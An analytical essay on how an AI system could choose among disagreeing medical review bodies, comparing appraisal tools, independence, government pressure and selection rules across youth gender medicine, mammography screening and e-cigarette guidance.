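In 2015 Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare told clinics to start puberty blockers "without delay", even when gender dysphoria was only probable, according to *Sex, Gender and Gender Identity*. After a Swedish government agency's systematic review found documented risks and insufficient evidence of benefit, the board decided that the risks outweighed the likely benefits. It now advises treatment only in exceptional cases or in research. Finland had moved in the same direction in 2020, putting psychological support first and having specialist hospitals decide on medical treatment case by case.

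Other European groups have made recommendations closer to those of the American societies. France's society of paediatric endocrinologists published a consensus in 2024 that supports blockers and hormones for suitable adolescents. In 2025 medical societies from Germany, Austria and Switzerland published a guideline that also supports them, after individual assessment. Its label, "S2k", means in the German system that representative experts reached agreement by a formal procedure. An S2k guideline doesn't require the systematic evidence review that Sweden began with.

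Sweden and Finland restrict treatment that French and German-speaking specialists support. This disagreement fits neither the European reversal that American critics of treatment often describe nor the international medical consensus that supporters often describe. Sweden and Finland also did not ban treatment outright, whereas more than half of American states have banned it in whole or in part.

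### The federal review

On 28 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Protecting Children from Chemical and Surgical Mutilation". The order barred federal support for medical transition for people under 19 and required HHS to publish a report on the evidence within 90 days, according to Manhattan Institute's *Gender Identity Federal Policy Update*. HHS released the report on 1 May and a revised version that November, with the reviewers' comments and its replies.

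The report is mostly a review of other reviews. Its search covered three medical and psychological databases and followed the method Cochrane recommends for such overviews, according to HHS's *Appendix 4 to Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025). The report rated the evidence on psychological outcomes, quality of life, regret and long-term health as very low quality, close to McMaster's ratings. It went further than Cass by concluding that doctors can't ethically justify blockers, hormones or surgery for minors with gender dysphoria, given the possible harms and the lack of demonstrated benefit.

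HHS withheld the names of nearly all its report's authors in May and published nine names in November. HHS's *Supplement to Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025) lists two psychiatrists, an endocrinologist, an internist who works on medical ethics, two philosophers, a political scientist, a specialist in research methods and a healthcare researcher from SEGM. Five of them disclosed payments for legal consulting or expert testimony in this field. The report accuses the societies' guideline writers of conflicts of interest, and many of those writers do provide the treatments. Whether an author earns income from testifying against a treatment or from providing it, readers have reason to check the argument rather than trust the author.

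HHS invited three of the societies that had criticised the report to review it. The American Psychiatric Association accepted, but the AAP and the Endocrine Society declined and so gave up a chance to put specific errors on record in HHS's own document. They may have thought that the report's answer was predetermined and that taking part would lend it credibility.

The American Psychiatric Association said that the report didn't explain clearly how its authors chose and appraised studies, and that it showed no sign that they had consulted patients, families or clinicians. It also accused them of relying heavily on Cass while ignoring her view that transition is the best outcome for some. HHS has since answered the complaint that the authors were anonymous by naming them, and the appendix at least describes a search method. The association's most serious objection was that the report dealt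 clearly with the potential harms of treatment but didn't apply similar scrutiny to the harms of withholding it. A report that concludes that treatment is unethical needs to weigh both kinds of harm.

Johan Bester, a professor of healthcare ethics at Saint Louis University, took a very different view in his own peer review, calling the report "methodologically rigorous" and agreeing with its main conclusions. In summarising them, he also noted that there is no compelling evidence that psychotherapy relieves gender dysphoria, although it helps with psychiatric distress in general and probably carries little risk. The low risk is a decent reason to try psychotherapy first, but a body that rejects hormones for lack of proven benefit can't present psychotherapy as the proven alternative.

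Critics have good reason to doubt the report's independence, because the president called the treatments mutilation in the executive order that commissioned it. That doesn't discredit the low certainty ratings, which the York and McMaster teams reached separately. The doubt applies more to the ethical conclusion, which depended on how the authors chose to weigh the possible harms.

HHS has since increased the pressure on the societies. In October 2026 HHS (2026) issued what it called a final demand for answers, asking the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the AMA, the Endocrine Society and others for a "clear, current statement" of their positions, along with their evidence and any plans to revise their guidance (Walker, 2026, *HHS Demands Answers From Medical Orgs Over Support for Youth Gender-Affirming Care*). The Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating whether the AAP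 and the Endocrine Society made misleading claims about treatment, and both have sued to stop the investigation. The AAP says it punishes medical speech.

The questions in the HHS letters are reasonable for any guideline writer, but the answers are harder to interpret because the government asking the questions also funds hospitals and runs investigations. A medical society that softens its position may be responding to the evidence or to pressure from the government. One that holds firm may be doing so because its lawyers have warned that a revision would look like an admission.

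## Whether one review body can be ranked above another

Deferring to review bodies would be easier for an AI system if one body clearly deserved more trust than the others. People face the same problem when their doctors disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson who can't judge the subject can have good reason to believe one expert over another. A scientist can test a colleague's claims against her own knowledge of the subject, which a layperson lacks.

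A deferring AI system is in the layperson's position by design. It may be able to follow a mammography trial, but it must not rely on its own reading, so it needs some other reason to prefer one review body over another.

### What a layperson can go on

Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
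- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

He thinks track records may be the best of these. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

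Recommendations rarely get this kind of test. No future event will show that "start at 40" was correct, because the advice depends partly on how much a false alarm matters. Findings are easier to check. Public Health England's 95% figure is partly a claim about disease, and researchers will be able to test that part once enough people have vaped for decades, but smokers have to decide whether to switch before then.

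A listener can use arguments in two ways. One is to understand the evidence and see that it supports the conclusion, which for an AI system would mean appraising the studies after all. The other is to watch the debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. An AI system can do this better than most people because it can read all the published replies. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. This problem has grown since 2001 because anyone can now get a fluent answer to every objection from a language model, which makes having an answer weaker evidence of knowledge.

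*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees that laypeople can't settle the issue for themselves, but doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably give them a better justified belief. Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". His sources work better in some disputes than in others, so it makes sense to try them on actual review bodies.

### Method

The obvious way to rank review bodies is by how carefully they work. *Clinical practice guidelines for the care of people experiencing chronic primary pain*, a 2025 plan for a review, describes AGREE II (Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation) as the most widely used tool for this. In Goldman's terms, the people who apply AGREE II are experts judging other experts.

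The manual, the AGREE Next Steps Consortium's *Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation II Instrument* (2009), sets out 23 items in six domains:

- scope and purpose (3 items)
- stakeholder involvement, including whether the developers sought patients' views (3)
- rigour of development, meaning how they found the evidence and got from it to recommendations (8)
- clarity of presentation (3)
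- applicability, such as advice on costs and obstacles (4)
- editorial independence from funders and competing interests (2)

At least two appraisers, and preferably four, rate each item from 1 to 7. They add up the ratings in a domain and convert the total to a percentage of the possible range. In the manual's example, four appraisers rate three items, and their ratings total 53. The lowest possible total is 12 and the highest is 84, so the score is (53 − 12) / (84 − 12), or 57%.

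AGREE II has limits that matter for ranking. Appraisers give a 1 when a guideline contains no relevant information, so a panel that worked carefully but described its work badly will score poorly. The manual sets no pass mark and says users shouldn't combine the six domain scores into one. The AGREE Research Trust's *AGREE II Instrument*, a page of answers to users' questions, adds that the importance of each domain depends on what the user needs. The tool also doesn't assess whether recommendations are clinically valid, so a panel could follow a thorough, well-documented process and still give bad advice.

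Florez, Brouwers and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the quality of recommendations from 161 clinical practice guidelines*, looked at whether guidelines with good methods also make good recommendations. They had 322 volunteers rate guidelines with a draft of AGREE-REX, a companion to AGREE II that covers the recommendations themselves and the reasons behind them. Two members of the research team rated the same guidelines with AGREE II. The correlation between the overall AGREE-REX score and each AGREE II domain score was below 0.30, except for applicability, where it was 0.38. A correlation of 0.30 means one score accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other.

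The true correlation is probably stronger than the measured one, because each guideline had only two AGREE-REX raters, whom the researchers had not trained, and noisy ratings lower a correlation. Even so, a high AGREE II score is weak grounds for trusting a particular recommendation. The guidelines also scored poorly on patients' values (3.85 out of 7) and policymakers' values (3.44), so it is often hard to find out how a recommendation weighed different values.

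#### York's appraisal of the gender guidelines

The University of York team that reviewed the evidence for Cass also appraised the guidelines, in *Clinical guidelines for children and adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence* (Taylor, Hall and colleagues, 2024). The team found 23 guidelines and similar documents published between 1998 and 2022, and appraised 19 of them because the other four gave no information about how they were developed. Only five of the 19 described a systematic approach to finding or selecting evidence, and most of those five applied it to just one or two aspects of care.

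Three appraisers scored each guideline with AGREE II and said whether they would recommend it for use. All three recommended only Sweden's and Finland's guidelines. The table gives some of the scores as percentages. WPATH is the World Professional Association for Transgender Health, an international society whose standards of care many clinics follow.

| Guideline | Rigour | Stakeholder involvement | Editorial independence | Recommended by all three |
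|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (2022) | 71 | 87 | 36 | Yes |
| Finland (2020) | 51 | 69 | 0 | Yes |
| Endocrine Society (2017) | 42 | 33 | 92 | No |
| WPATH (2022) | 35 | 63 | 39 | No |
| South African HIV Clinicians Society (2021) | 21 | 59 | 69 | No |
| American Academy of Pediatrics (2018) | 12 | 26 | 69 | No |

The York team preferred the Swedish and Finnish guidelines because they explained how their developers had used the evidence. That is a good reason, and the American Academy of Pediatrics' 12% for rigour is hard to dismiss. But the ranking depends on how much weight each domain gets. A plain average of all six scores, which AGREE II advises against, gives Sweden 66%, Finland 57% and the Endocrine Society 54%. Counting editorial independence twice raises the Endocrine Society to 59% and lowers Finland to 48%. Finland's zero for editorial independence means every appraiser gave the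 lowest rating on both items, probably because the document didn't discuss funding or interests. It isn't evidence that anyone influenced the panel.

York was right to give rigour the most weight when the question is whether a guideline follows the evidence. Someone worried mainly about conflicts of interest could still read the same table differently. The appraisal is also connected to one side of the dispute, because NHS England paid for it to inform the Cass Review, though York says the funder had no role in the conclusions. The appraisal doesn't cover the later French and German-language guidelines because its searches ended in 2022.

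People also disagree about what the appraisal concluded. A letter claimed the appraisal found that the South African guideline "should not be followed". A 2025 South African reply, *Rebuttal to 'Gender affirming healthcare' is not what the family physician needs to know*, says that York didn't single out any guideline for dismissal and that none scored above 70% in all six domains. Both statements are correct, and even Sweden's guideline scored only 25% for applicability. But the reply leaves out that York recommended two guidelines and that the South African one wasn't among them. An AI system that relied on either account would misreport York's findings, so it should read the appraisal itself.

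#### ACP's choice of guidelines

For its 2026 advice on mammograms, the American College of Physicians (ACP) screened guidelines by method, excluding the radiologists' review as unsystematic and others as out of date. The American Cancer Society's 2015 guideline is not among the five it used.

These criteria are reasonable because an outsider can check them. For example, an outsider can check whether the reviewers searched for every study by a method they had fixed in advance. But applying the criteria didn't resolve the main disagreement, because the US task force's guideline and the Canadian draft both met them.

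AGREE II would help even less with e-cigarettes. The AGREE Research Trust says that documents which don't follow standard guideline methods tend to score poorly, especially for rigour. Public Health England's announcement and WHO's page of questions and answers would probably both score poorly, so their scores wouldn't help a smoker decide which to believe.

### Specialists and their interests

The American College of Radiology asked the American College of Physicians to defer to breast cancer specialists. The request is appealing because radiologists know far more about mammograms than general internists do.

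Goldman distinguishes primary questions, which a field sets out to answer, from secondary questions, which are about the state of the evidence and what other researchers make of it. Someone can be an expert on the secondary questions alone. A radiologist is clearly an expert on whether a shadow on an image looks like cancer, but needs more than experience in reading images to judge whether inviting every woman of 42 for screening prevents enough deaths to justify the false alarms.

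That experience can even mislead. When a radiologist calls a shadow suspicious, a biopsy soon shows whether it was cancer, and this feedback helps her improve. She gets no such feedback about overdiagnosis. A woman whose cancer would never have harmed her is treated, survives and is grateful, just like a woman whose life the mammogram saved. A specialist may see hundreds of these apparent successes without being able to tell which women were overdiagnosed.

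Radiologists also earn money from mammograms. Goldman cites 1999 research on economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but a gap that large is a reason for caution. If two experts differ only in that one has a stake in the answer, Goldman thinks a layperson should trust the other.

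One way to limit the influence of such interests is to let specialists give evidence and comment on drafts, but not vote.

 

Keeping specialists from voting also has a drawback. ACP recommended mammograms every two years but quoted the chance of a false positive from yearly ones, and a radiologist with a vote might have insisted on the lower figure for biennial screening. Goldman notes that leaving a point of view out of an expert community can itself be a bias, because the community may then miss evidence or fail to see why it matters.

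AGREE II has one item on whether the group included all the relevant professions and another on whether it recorded and dealt with competing interests. The first item covers people involved at any stage, so a panel can satisfy it with specialists who advise but don't vote. That arrangement seems the best available for screening, where generalists can understand the evidence once someone explains the technology.

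Conflicts of interest are less useful for ranking review bodies when both sides have them. Goldman says this is common, and it is the case in youth gender medicine. An AI system can easily find the disclosures, but it can't determine from them which interest biased a review more. A bias shared by a whole profession is even harder to detect, because the colleagues who could vouch for an expert share it too.

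### Counting bodies that copy one another

If interests cancel out, the size of a majority matters only when its members reached their views at least partly on their own. The Endocrine Society appeals to numbers when it cites the 20 or more societies that back its guideline.

Suppose an AI system starts with even odds on whether a treatment relieves depression. Suppose also that a review body will say yes 80% of the time if the treatment works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. A yes is then twice as likely if the treatment works, so one yes moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%.

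If ten bodies review the evidence independently and all conclude that the treatment works, each conclusion doubles the odds that it does, raising them from 1:1 to 1,024:1, a probability of over 99.9%. If nine of the ten copy the first, they would agree with it whether or not the treatment works, so the odds stay at 2:1.

Most real cases fall in between. Suppose each of the other nine has a 90% chance of copying the first and a 10% chance of doing its own review. Once the first has said yes, each of the others says yes 98% of the time if the treatment works and 94% of the time if it doesn't. Each extra yes multiplies the odds that the treatment works by only about 1.04, and all nine together multiply them by about 1.46.

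| Bodies that say yes | Odds that the treatment works | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2:1 | 67% |
| Ten, of which nine always copy the first | 2:1 | 67% |
| Ten, of which nine usually copy the first | 2.9:1 | 74% |
| Two, both independent | 4:1 | 80% |
| Ten, all independent | 1,024:1 | over 99.9% |

So ten bodies that mostly copy one another are weaker evidence than two independent ones. One independent body that says no would also roughly cancel the ten. If it has the same accuracy, it says no 20% of the time when the treatment works and 60% of the time when it doesn't, so its no divides the odds by three and brings the probability back to about 49%.

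Goldman proves that a second opinion adds something only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who agrees 40% of the time regardless of the truth adds no more than someone who always agrees. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that people may treat experts as independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that independence is a poor default because experts in the same field very often share an influence.

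York's appraisal suggests that he was right, at least about gender medicine. Taylor and colleagues traced how the guidelines cited and used each other. Early versions of two, the Endocrine Society's from 2009 and WPATH's from 2012, had influenced nearly all the national and regional ones. The Australian guideline began as a draft based on WPATH's, for example, and New Zealand's adopted many recommendations from both. WPATH also co-sponsored the Endocrine Society's guideline, commented on drafts and adopted its recommendations.

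Some of the citations are also circular. WPATH's 2022 edition supports its recommendations by citing the Australian and New Zealand guidelines and two American ones, all of which drew heavily on WPATH's previous edition. York suggests that these links may explain the apparent consensus on points where evidence was lacking.

A national panel that cites WPATH's guideline may have checked its reasoning for problems and decided it was sound, and Goldman would count that as a partly independent opinion. Sweden's board did something like this when it compared the recommendations of WPATH, the Endocrine Society, Finland and Norway with its own evidence review. York couldn't tell why the panels behind the other guidelines had adopted their recommendations, so those panels' agreement should count for little until they explain their reasons.

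Agreement among critics of treatment should be discounted in the same way. An AI system would be wrong to count Cass, the federal report and the American plastic surgeons as three separate findings of weak evidence, since the surgeons relied partly on the other two. York and McMaster are more independent of each other, though they reviewed many of the same studies.

On mammography, the review bodies copy each other's conclusions less but share a lot of evidence, since Canada's task force and ACP both drew on the US task force's work. When the three agree about the size of an effect, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the original review. Their disagreement about what to recommend can't be due to copying, so it is better evidence that they weigh the effects differently.

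### Independence from government

Government backing often goes with better work. Florez and colleagues found that guidelines from government-supported organisations scored an average of 5.02 out of 7 for the quality of their recommendations, compared with 3.89 for those from professional societies. Amir Qaseem, a co-author of the study, works for ACP, a professional society, so the result doesn't favour his employer. Both gender guidelines that York recommended also came from national government bodies. Governments can pay for proper evidence reviews, and their panels may have less to gain from a particular treatment.

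A government can punish a panel for its conclusions. Canada's government suspended its task force in March 2025, amid criticism of the panel's breast screening advice, and replaced it in June 2026. The government may have wanted to reform outdated methods, which it is entitled to do because it pays for the panel, or it may have wanted to be rid of a panel whose advice was unpopular. The timing fits both explanations. A fair test is whether the government would have made the same changes if the panel had recommended mammograms from age 40, but nobody can observe that.

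The suspension is not evidence about the quality of the 2024 draft, because the panel had already written it. ACP seems to have agreed, since it used the draft as a source in April 2026, while the task force was still suspended. The panel's replacement matters more for future advice, because the new members know what happened to the old panel. Some readers will wonder whether they felt pressured if they recommend routine mammograms from 40, but the old advice will carry more weight than before if they repeat it, because they will have had a reason to avoid it.

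The US task force has a similar weakness. The health secretary appoints its volunteer members. Under federal law, the members and their recommendations should be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* that the secretary can remove members at will and review recommendations before they take effect. The ruling kept in place the requirement that insurers cover what the task force recommends.

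The 2024 advice on mammograms came before that ruling, under different political leadership, so later changes to the panel can't have affected it. Besides the name of the task force, an AI system therefore needs to know the date of the recommendation, who was on the panel at the time, and whether the secretary had replaced members or blocked earlier drafts.

### Which criteria settle anything

The most useful criteria are a body's method and whether it did its own review or adopted someone else's, because outsiders can check both from published documents. To judge method, they can see whether the body searched for all the evidence and explained how it got from that evidence to its advice. These checks are good at identifying bodies that deserve less weight. In gender medicine, they justify giving little weight to the number of societies on either side, and more to the York, McMaster and Swedish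 reviews.

Appraisal tools such as AGREE II rarely produce a single winner. The American and Canadian task forces' mammography guidelines both meet the standard, so an appraiser who wanted to rank one above the other would have to decide which AGREE II domains matter most, and the dispute would then be about scoring instead of screening.

The other two criteria also mostly replace one dispute with another. Whether to defer to radiologists depends on whether the question is about images or about weighing benefits and harms, and that is much of what radiologists and ACP disagree about. Whether to distrust a panel because of its government depends on the government's motives. Interests and political pressure are still good reasons to check a body's reasoning more closely, and a large difference between two bodies in these respects can break a tie.

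Even a reliable ranking would apply more to findings than to recommendations. Sweden's board could deserve more trust than the Endocrine Society on the strength of the evidence, but that would not by itself give it a better claim to decide how to weigh an adolescent's wish to avoid a deep voice against the risk of infertility.

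## Rules for choosing one verdict to report

An AI system that can't tell which review body deserves the most trust could still follow a fixed rule for choosing one, and report that body's verdict. The reason for wanting a single verdict is an argument with three premises:

1. A formal review grades the evidence more reliably than the AI system would.
2. If so, a truthful answer about the evidence should report the review's verdict instead of the system's own.
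3. There is one such verdict to report.

For most medical questions this is a good argument. Review bodies agree that smoking causes lung cancer, and an AI system that regraded the studies behind that conclusion would only add a chance of error. The claim about reliability could stop being true as AI systems improve, but we can assume for now that it holds.

When reviews disagree, the last premise is false. The US task force and the American College of Physicians (ACP) may both grade evidence better than the system does, but they give a 42-year-old woman different advice, so "the review's verdict" no longer refers to anything. A selection rule replaces that phrase with a more specific one, such as "the newest review's verdict". This usually produces an answer, but the argument works only if the rule also favours the verdict that is more likely to be right. Otherwise the system is reporting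 that verdict for a reason unrelated to whether it is true.

### Place, date and caution

The most natural rule is to report the current verdict of the health authority in the user's country. The best argument for it is that people get their care from a particular health service or insurer, and the national authority often influences what it offers. The main problem is that the AI system would describe the same drug or test differently from one country to the next.

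Another rule is to report the most recently published verdict. A later panel can read everything an earlier one read, along with newer studies and any criticism of the earlier verdict. But a new verdict doesn't always rest on new evidence. ACP published its mammography guidance two years after the task force did, yet NEJM Clinician reports that ACP drew on the systematic reviews the task force had used, along with Canadian and European ones. ACP also reaffirmed its own advice from 2019, according to the same report. In March 2026, a system following this rule would have told a 42-year-old woman to have a mammogram. In May, it would have told her to talk it over with her doctor first, although nobody had published a new trial comparing screening with no screening.

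The newest verdict on puberty blockers comes from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), an independent agency funded by the federal government. On 16 November 2026, the council conditionally recommended that blockers be available to suitable under-18s who have started puberty (Wisbey, 2026, *Landmark review backs puberty blockers for Australian youth*). AusPATH, a professional body that welcomed the advice, says the recommendation covers young people "with or without distress" (*NHMRC interim advice strengthens the foundation for evidence-based gender affirming care*, 2026). That is broader than the Endocrine Society's 2017 guideline, which suggests blockers only for intense and lasting dysphoria.

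The Australian review also weakens the best argument for preferring the latest verdict. According to HeadTopics' *NHMRC interim advice says puberty blockers can remain an option*, the council's reviewers rated the overall certainty of the evidence as low and found that blockers may improve how well young people function and may reduce suicidal behaviour. They found no eligible evidence on fertility or bone health, whereas the earlier University of York review had found several studies in which bone density fell. The two teams probably included different kinds of study. A system that reported only the newer review would omit a possible harm that the older one had described.

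Choosing by date also favours organisations that publish often. WHO put out statements on e-cigarettes in 2020, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, while Public Health England closed in 2021 and can't issue any more. The Endocrine Society is updating its 2017 guideline, so the newest verdict on blockers may change again. Whoever applies this rule also has to decide whether interim advice counts, because the Australian council is taking comments until 18 January and doesn't expect to publish its full guidelines until 2028.

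A system could instead report the most cautious verdict. This appeals to people who build systems for millions of users, because a mistake repeated that many times could do a lot of damage. But a panel can be cautious about the treatment or about the disease, and the bodies in all three disputes consider themselves the cautious ones.

ACP and the radiologists are cautious about different harms. ACP is concerned about false positives and overtreatment, while the radiologists are concerned about cancer and warned that ACP's guidelines "may contribute to thousands of additional breast cancer deaths" (HealthDay, 2026). On e-cigarettes, WHO (2020) said that "the safest approach is not to consume either" them or tobacco. That is the safest choice, but a man who has failed to quit cigarettes four times may not be able to give up both, and the cautious advice for him may be to switch to e-cigarettes.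 The Standard's *Ban flavoured vapes WHO says urging tobacco style controls* notes that some governments see vapes as a key tool for reducing deaths from smoking.

In gender medicine, the US health department (HHS) was cautious about irreversible treatment, but the Australian council advised that withholding care to "wait and see" can itself damage a young person's health. Years earlier, the Endocrine Society's guideline panel had similarly replied to critics that doctors who withheld hormonal treatment when it was indicated "would fall short in their duty of care". *Red flag*, a Gender Clinic News article critical of the treatment, quotes this reply.

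Defining the cautious verdict as the one whose worst plausible outcome is least bad might remove the ambiguity, but the system would still have to weigh benefits against harms itself. For mammograms, the worst outcome of skipping them is an avoidable death, and the worst common outcome of having them is needless cancer treatment. The definition therefore favours screening at 42, but it also favours screening at 32, because some women of 32 die of breast cancer too. To avoid favouring screening at 32, the system would have to consider how likely and how bad each outcome is, which is the judgement it was trying to leave to the panels.

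### Jadad's procedure

In Jadad, Cook and Browman (1997), in *A guide to interpreting discordant systematic reviews*, doctors and policymakers got a rule designed for this problem. It is a decision procedure for choosing between systematic reviews of the same treatment that reach different results, and it works like this:

1. Check whether the reviews ask the same question. If they don't, choose the one closest to the decision at hand and stop.
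2. If they do, check whether they include the same trials.
3. If the trials are the same, compare the quality of the reviews and choose the best. If the quality is equal, compare how the reviewers extracted the data, whether they pooled trials that were too different, and how they did the pooling.
4. If the trials differ, check whether the reviewers had the same criteria for including them. If so, compare how well each team searched and applied its criteria. If not, compare whether they included unpublished studies, how good the trials were, whether they excluded any languages, and whether they had data on individual patients.

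The best thing about this procedure is that it looks for the source of the disagreement, and every comparison in it is relevant to which review is more likely to be right. A review's publication date or the user's address is much less relevant.

People who follow the 1997 procedure often choose different reviews. *How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews?* describes a replication of 21 published uses of the procedure. The replicators, who could not see the original choices and followed instructions they had agreed on beforehand, chose a different review in 13 cases. The 1997 paper gives little guidance on how to carry out the steps, and users had filled the gaps in their own ways. For example, five took "publication status" to mean how recent a review was, whereas the replicators took it to mean whether the review included unpublished work.

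The conclusions varied less than the choices of review, with the replicators reaching the same kind of result as the original users, either a benefit or no clear effect, in 18 of the 21 cases. The three mismatches were partly due to statistical cutoffs. In one, on fluoride for preventing white spots on teeth during orthodontic treatment, the original users chose a review with a risk ratio of 0.39 and a confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.59. The replicators also chose a review with a ratio of 0.46 and an interval of 0.18 to 1.15. The estimates are close, but the first counts as a benefit and the second as no clear effect. Conversely, two reviews of surgery for broken upper arms counted as agreeing because neither found a clear effect, although their estimated ratios were 1.20 and 0.71.

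This is mildly encouraging for judging whether a treatment works, though 18 of the 21 uses concerned bones and joints. But the replicators also found a flaw in the design. The procedure compares the quality of reviews only when they include the same trials, which never happened in the 21 cases. It could therefore select a careless review without anyone having checked its quality. It also ignores the date of the last search, the number of trials and the certainty ratings.

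Until a better tool exists, the replicators suggest a simpler approach: choose the review that is closest to the question, most recent, most comprehensive and least open to bias. They don't say what to do when these criteria favor different reviews. They were also planning an automated successor called WISEST (Which Systematic Review Is Best), which an AI system could presumably run.

Even a perfect version of the procedure wouldn't settle the medical disagreements, because it chooses between reviews, and the medical bodies differ mainly over recommendations. The American bodies rely on much the same mammogram trials, so the procedure would next compare the reviews' quality. The chosen review would estimate how many deaths screening prevents, but a panel would still have to decide whether that benefit justified the false alarms. Jadad and colleagues designed the procedure for reviews of randomised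 trials, and no such trials of puberty blockers in minors have been completed.

The procedure works better for e-cigarettes. The headline conclusions from Public Health England and WHO use different comparators, so the procedure stops at the first step, and the system only has to ask what the user wants to know. A smoker gets Public Health England's answer, and a teenager who has never smoked gets WHO's.

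### Averages and the system's own judgement

Averaging the verdicts seems fair because it counts every one. It is also statistically sound in the right setting, since averaging tends to cancel out independent errors. The modellers' median of 1.3 extra deaths prevented per 1,000 women is an average of this kind, and it is meaningful because all six teams were estimating the same quantity.

Averaging doesn't work for recommendations, because they aren't estimates. The average of "start at 40" and "start at 50" is 45, which neither the task force nor ACP recommends. The American Cancer Society recommends routine screening from 45, but for its own reasons, and the average of the other two panels' advice would be right only by coincidence. ACP's advice also can't be reduced to a single starting age, because it recommends discussing screening in the forties rather than waiting until 50.

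An AI system has even less to average when reviews of e-cigarettes disagree. Public Health England described them as "95% less harmful", but WHO said in 2019 that nobody had conclusively estimated the level of risk, according to The News International. There is no number halfway between "95% less harmful" and "undoubtedly harmful", just as there is no midpoint between offering puberty blockers in ordinary care and offering them only in a trial.

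A more sophisticated rule would average the verdicts using GRADE's categories. QNews' *Australia's peak medical research body backs puberty blockers for trans youth* lists the five that the Australian council used: strongly for, conditionally for, conditional for either option, conditionally against and strongly against. Suppose a system scores these from +2 to −2. A panel strongly for a treatment and a panel strongly against it would average 0, or "conditional for either option", which GRADE panels use when neither option is clearly better. The system would then report a view that neither panel holds, since both think one option is clearly better. An average of 0 seems more reasonable when one panel is conditionally for the treatment and the other conditionally against it. Cass and HHS didn't use these categories for their advice, so the system would also have to make up scores for them.

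The remaining rule is for the system to read both reports and give the verdict of the body that reasoned better. This rule can make sense even if reviewers grade evidence better than the system does. Suppose each of two bodies is right about a yes-or-no finding 80% of the time, the system is right 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. On an ordinary question, the system should defer to the bodies. When they disagree, exactly one is right, and each is equally likely to be. The system's own judgement would then pick the right one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

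The real advantage would be smaller, because panels split on hard questions, where the system would probably do worse than usual, and because it was trained on much of the same literature the panels used. Still, it would be a better tiebreaker than chance if it were right more than half the time. Comparing two arguments can also be easier than grading a body of research from scratch. For instance, a system could detect that ACP quotes a false-positive rate for a schedule ACP doesn't recommend.

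Choosing the better-reasoned review works when the disagreement is about findings. But if two panels differ only in how many false alarms they would accept to prevent a death, neither has reasoned better, and the system would have to choose between them based on its own values. It would also be attaching a respected name to its own opinion. A woman who hears "the American College of Physicians advises talking to your doctor first" will assume the system is deferring to doctors, even though it chose which doctors to quote.

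### The rules applied to the three cases

The table shows what a system would report if it knew only the verdicts, their dates and the bodies that issued them. Two of the rules require more information. The system can't follow Jadad's procedure without knowing which trials each review included, unless the reviews address different questions, and it can't judge the reasoning without knowing the reasons each body gave.

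| Rule | Mammogram at 42 | E-cigarettes | Puberty blockers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority | US: every two years. Canada: not routinely (2024 draft) | England: a small fraction of the risks of smoking | England: only in research. Australia: can be considered |
| Most recent | ACP: discuss it first | WHO: harmful | Australia: can be considered |
| Most cautious about the treatment or product | Canada: not routinely | WHO: harmful | HHS: unethical for minors |
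| Most cautious about the untreated problem | Radiologists: every year | England, for a smoker: switch | Australia: can be considered |
| Jadad's procedure | No answer without the trials | Smoker: England's verdict. Non-smoker: WHO's | No answer without the studies |
| Average | Start at 45 | Meaningless | Meaningless |
| Better reasoning | No answer without the reasons | No answer without the reasons | No answer without the reasons |

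An AI system that follows the national rule would tell an American woman of 42 to have a mammogram, while one that reports the most recent verdict would tell her to talk to her doctor first. Depending on the rule, a smoker in Manchester would be told either that vaping carries a small fraction of the risk of smoking or that it is harmful. Parents in London would be told either that their child can have puberty blockers only in research or that doctors can consider them in ordinary care. Choosing the most cautious verdict can give opposite answers in every column, depending on what "cautious" means.

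### What is advised here and what is true

The national rule is the strongest of these because users can act on the verdict it selects. A woman in Ohio who wants to know whether she will have to pay for a mammogram needs the task force's verdict, because that verdict widened insurance coverage. ACP has 163,000 members and published more recently, but its advice doesn't affect what she pays.

The rule is a less reliable guide to which treatments are available than it seems, because the body that gives advice may not control the clinics. Australia's federal health minister, Mark Butler, asked for the new guidelines but said that states and territories alone decide on public gender services, as Wisbey reports. Queensland had already paused hormonal treatment for new patients under 18, and the Northern Territory had announced that it would stop funding such treatment. A family in Brisbane that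 heard only the national verdict would learn that blockers "can be considered", then find that the local public clinic wasn't offering them to new patients.

The problem is different in the United States, where nobody has settled who the national authority is. HHS rejects medical treatment for minors, while most of the large medical societies support access. The federal government also proposed ending Medicaid and children's health insurance funding for this care, and the Endocrine Society (2026) objected that qualified professionals should make these decisions with patients and families. A system that follows the government could change its answer after an election even if the studies stayed the same, while one that follows the profession has to choose among societies. Canada's government replaced its task force in June 2026, so a Canadian woman may have only the old panel's draft.

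A more basic problem with the national rule is that it can give conflicting answers to the same question, even where each country has one clear authority. Suppose two sisters aged 42 live across a river from each other, one in Detroit and one in Windsor, Ontario, and both ask whether the benefits of a mammogram outweigh the harms. The system would tell the sister in Detroit that they do and the sister in Windsor that they probably don't. The trials are the same for both women, and nobody has shown that women in Windsor mind false alarms more. If the system presents its answers as facts about mammograms, at least one is wrong.

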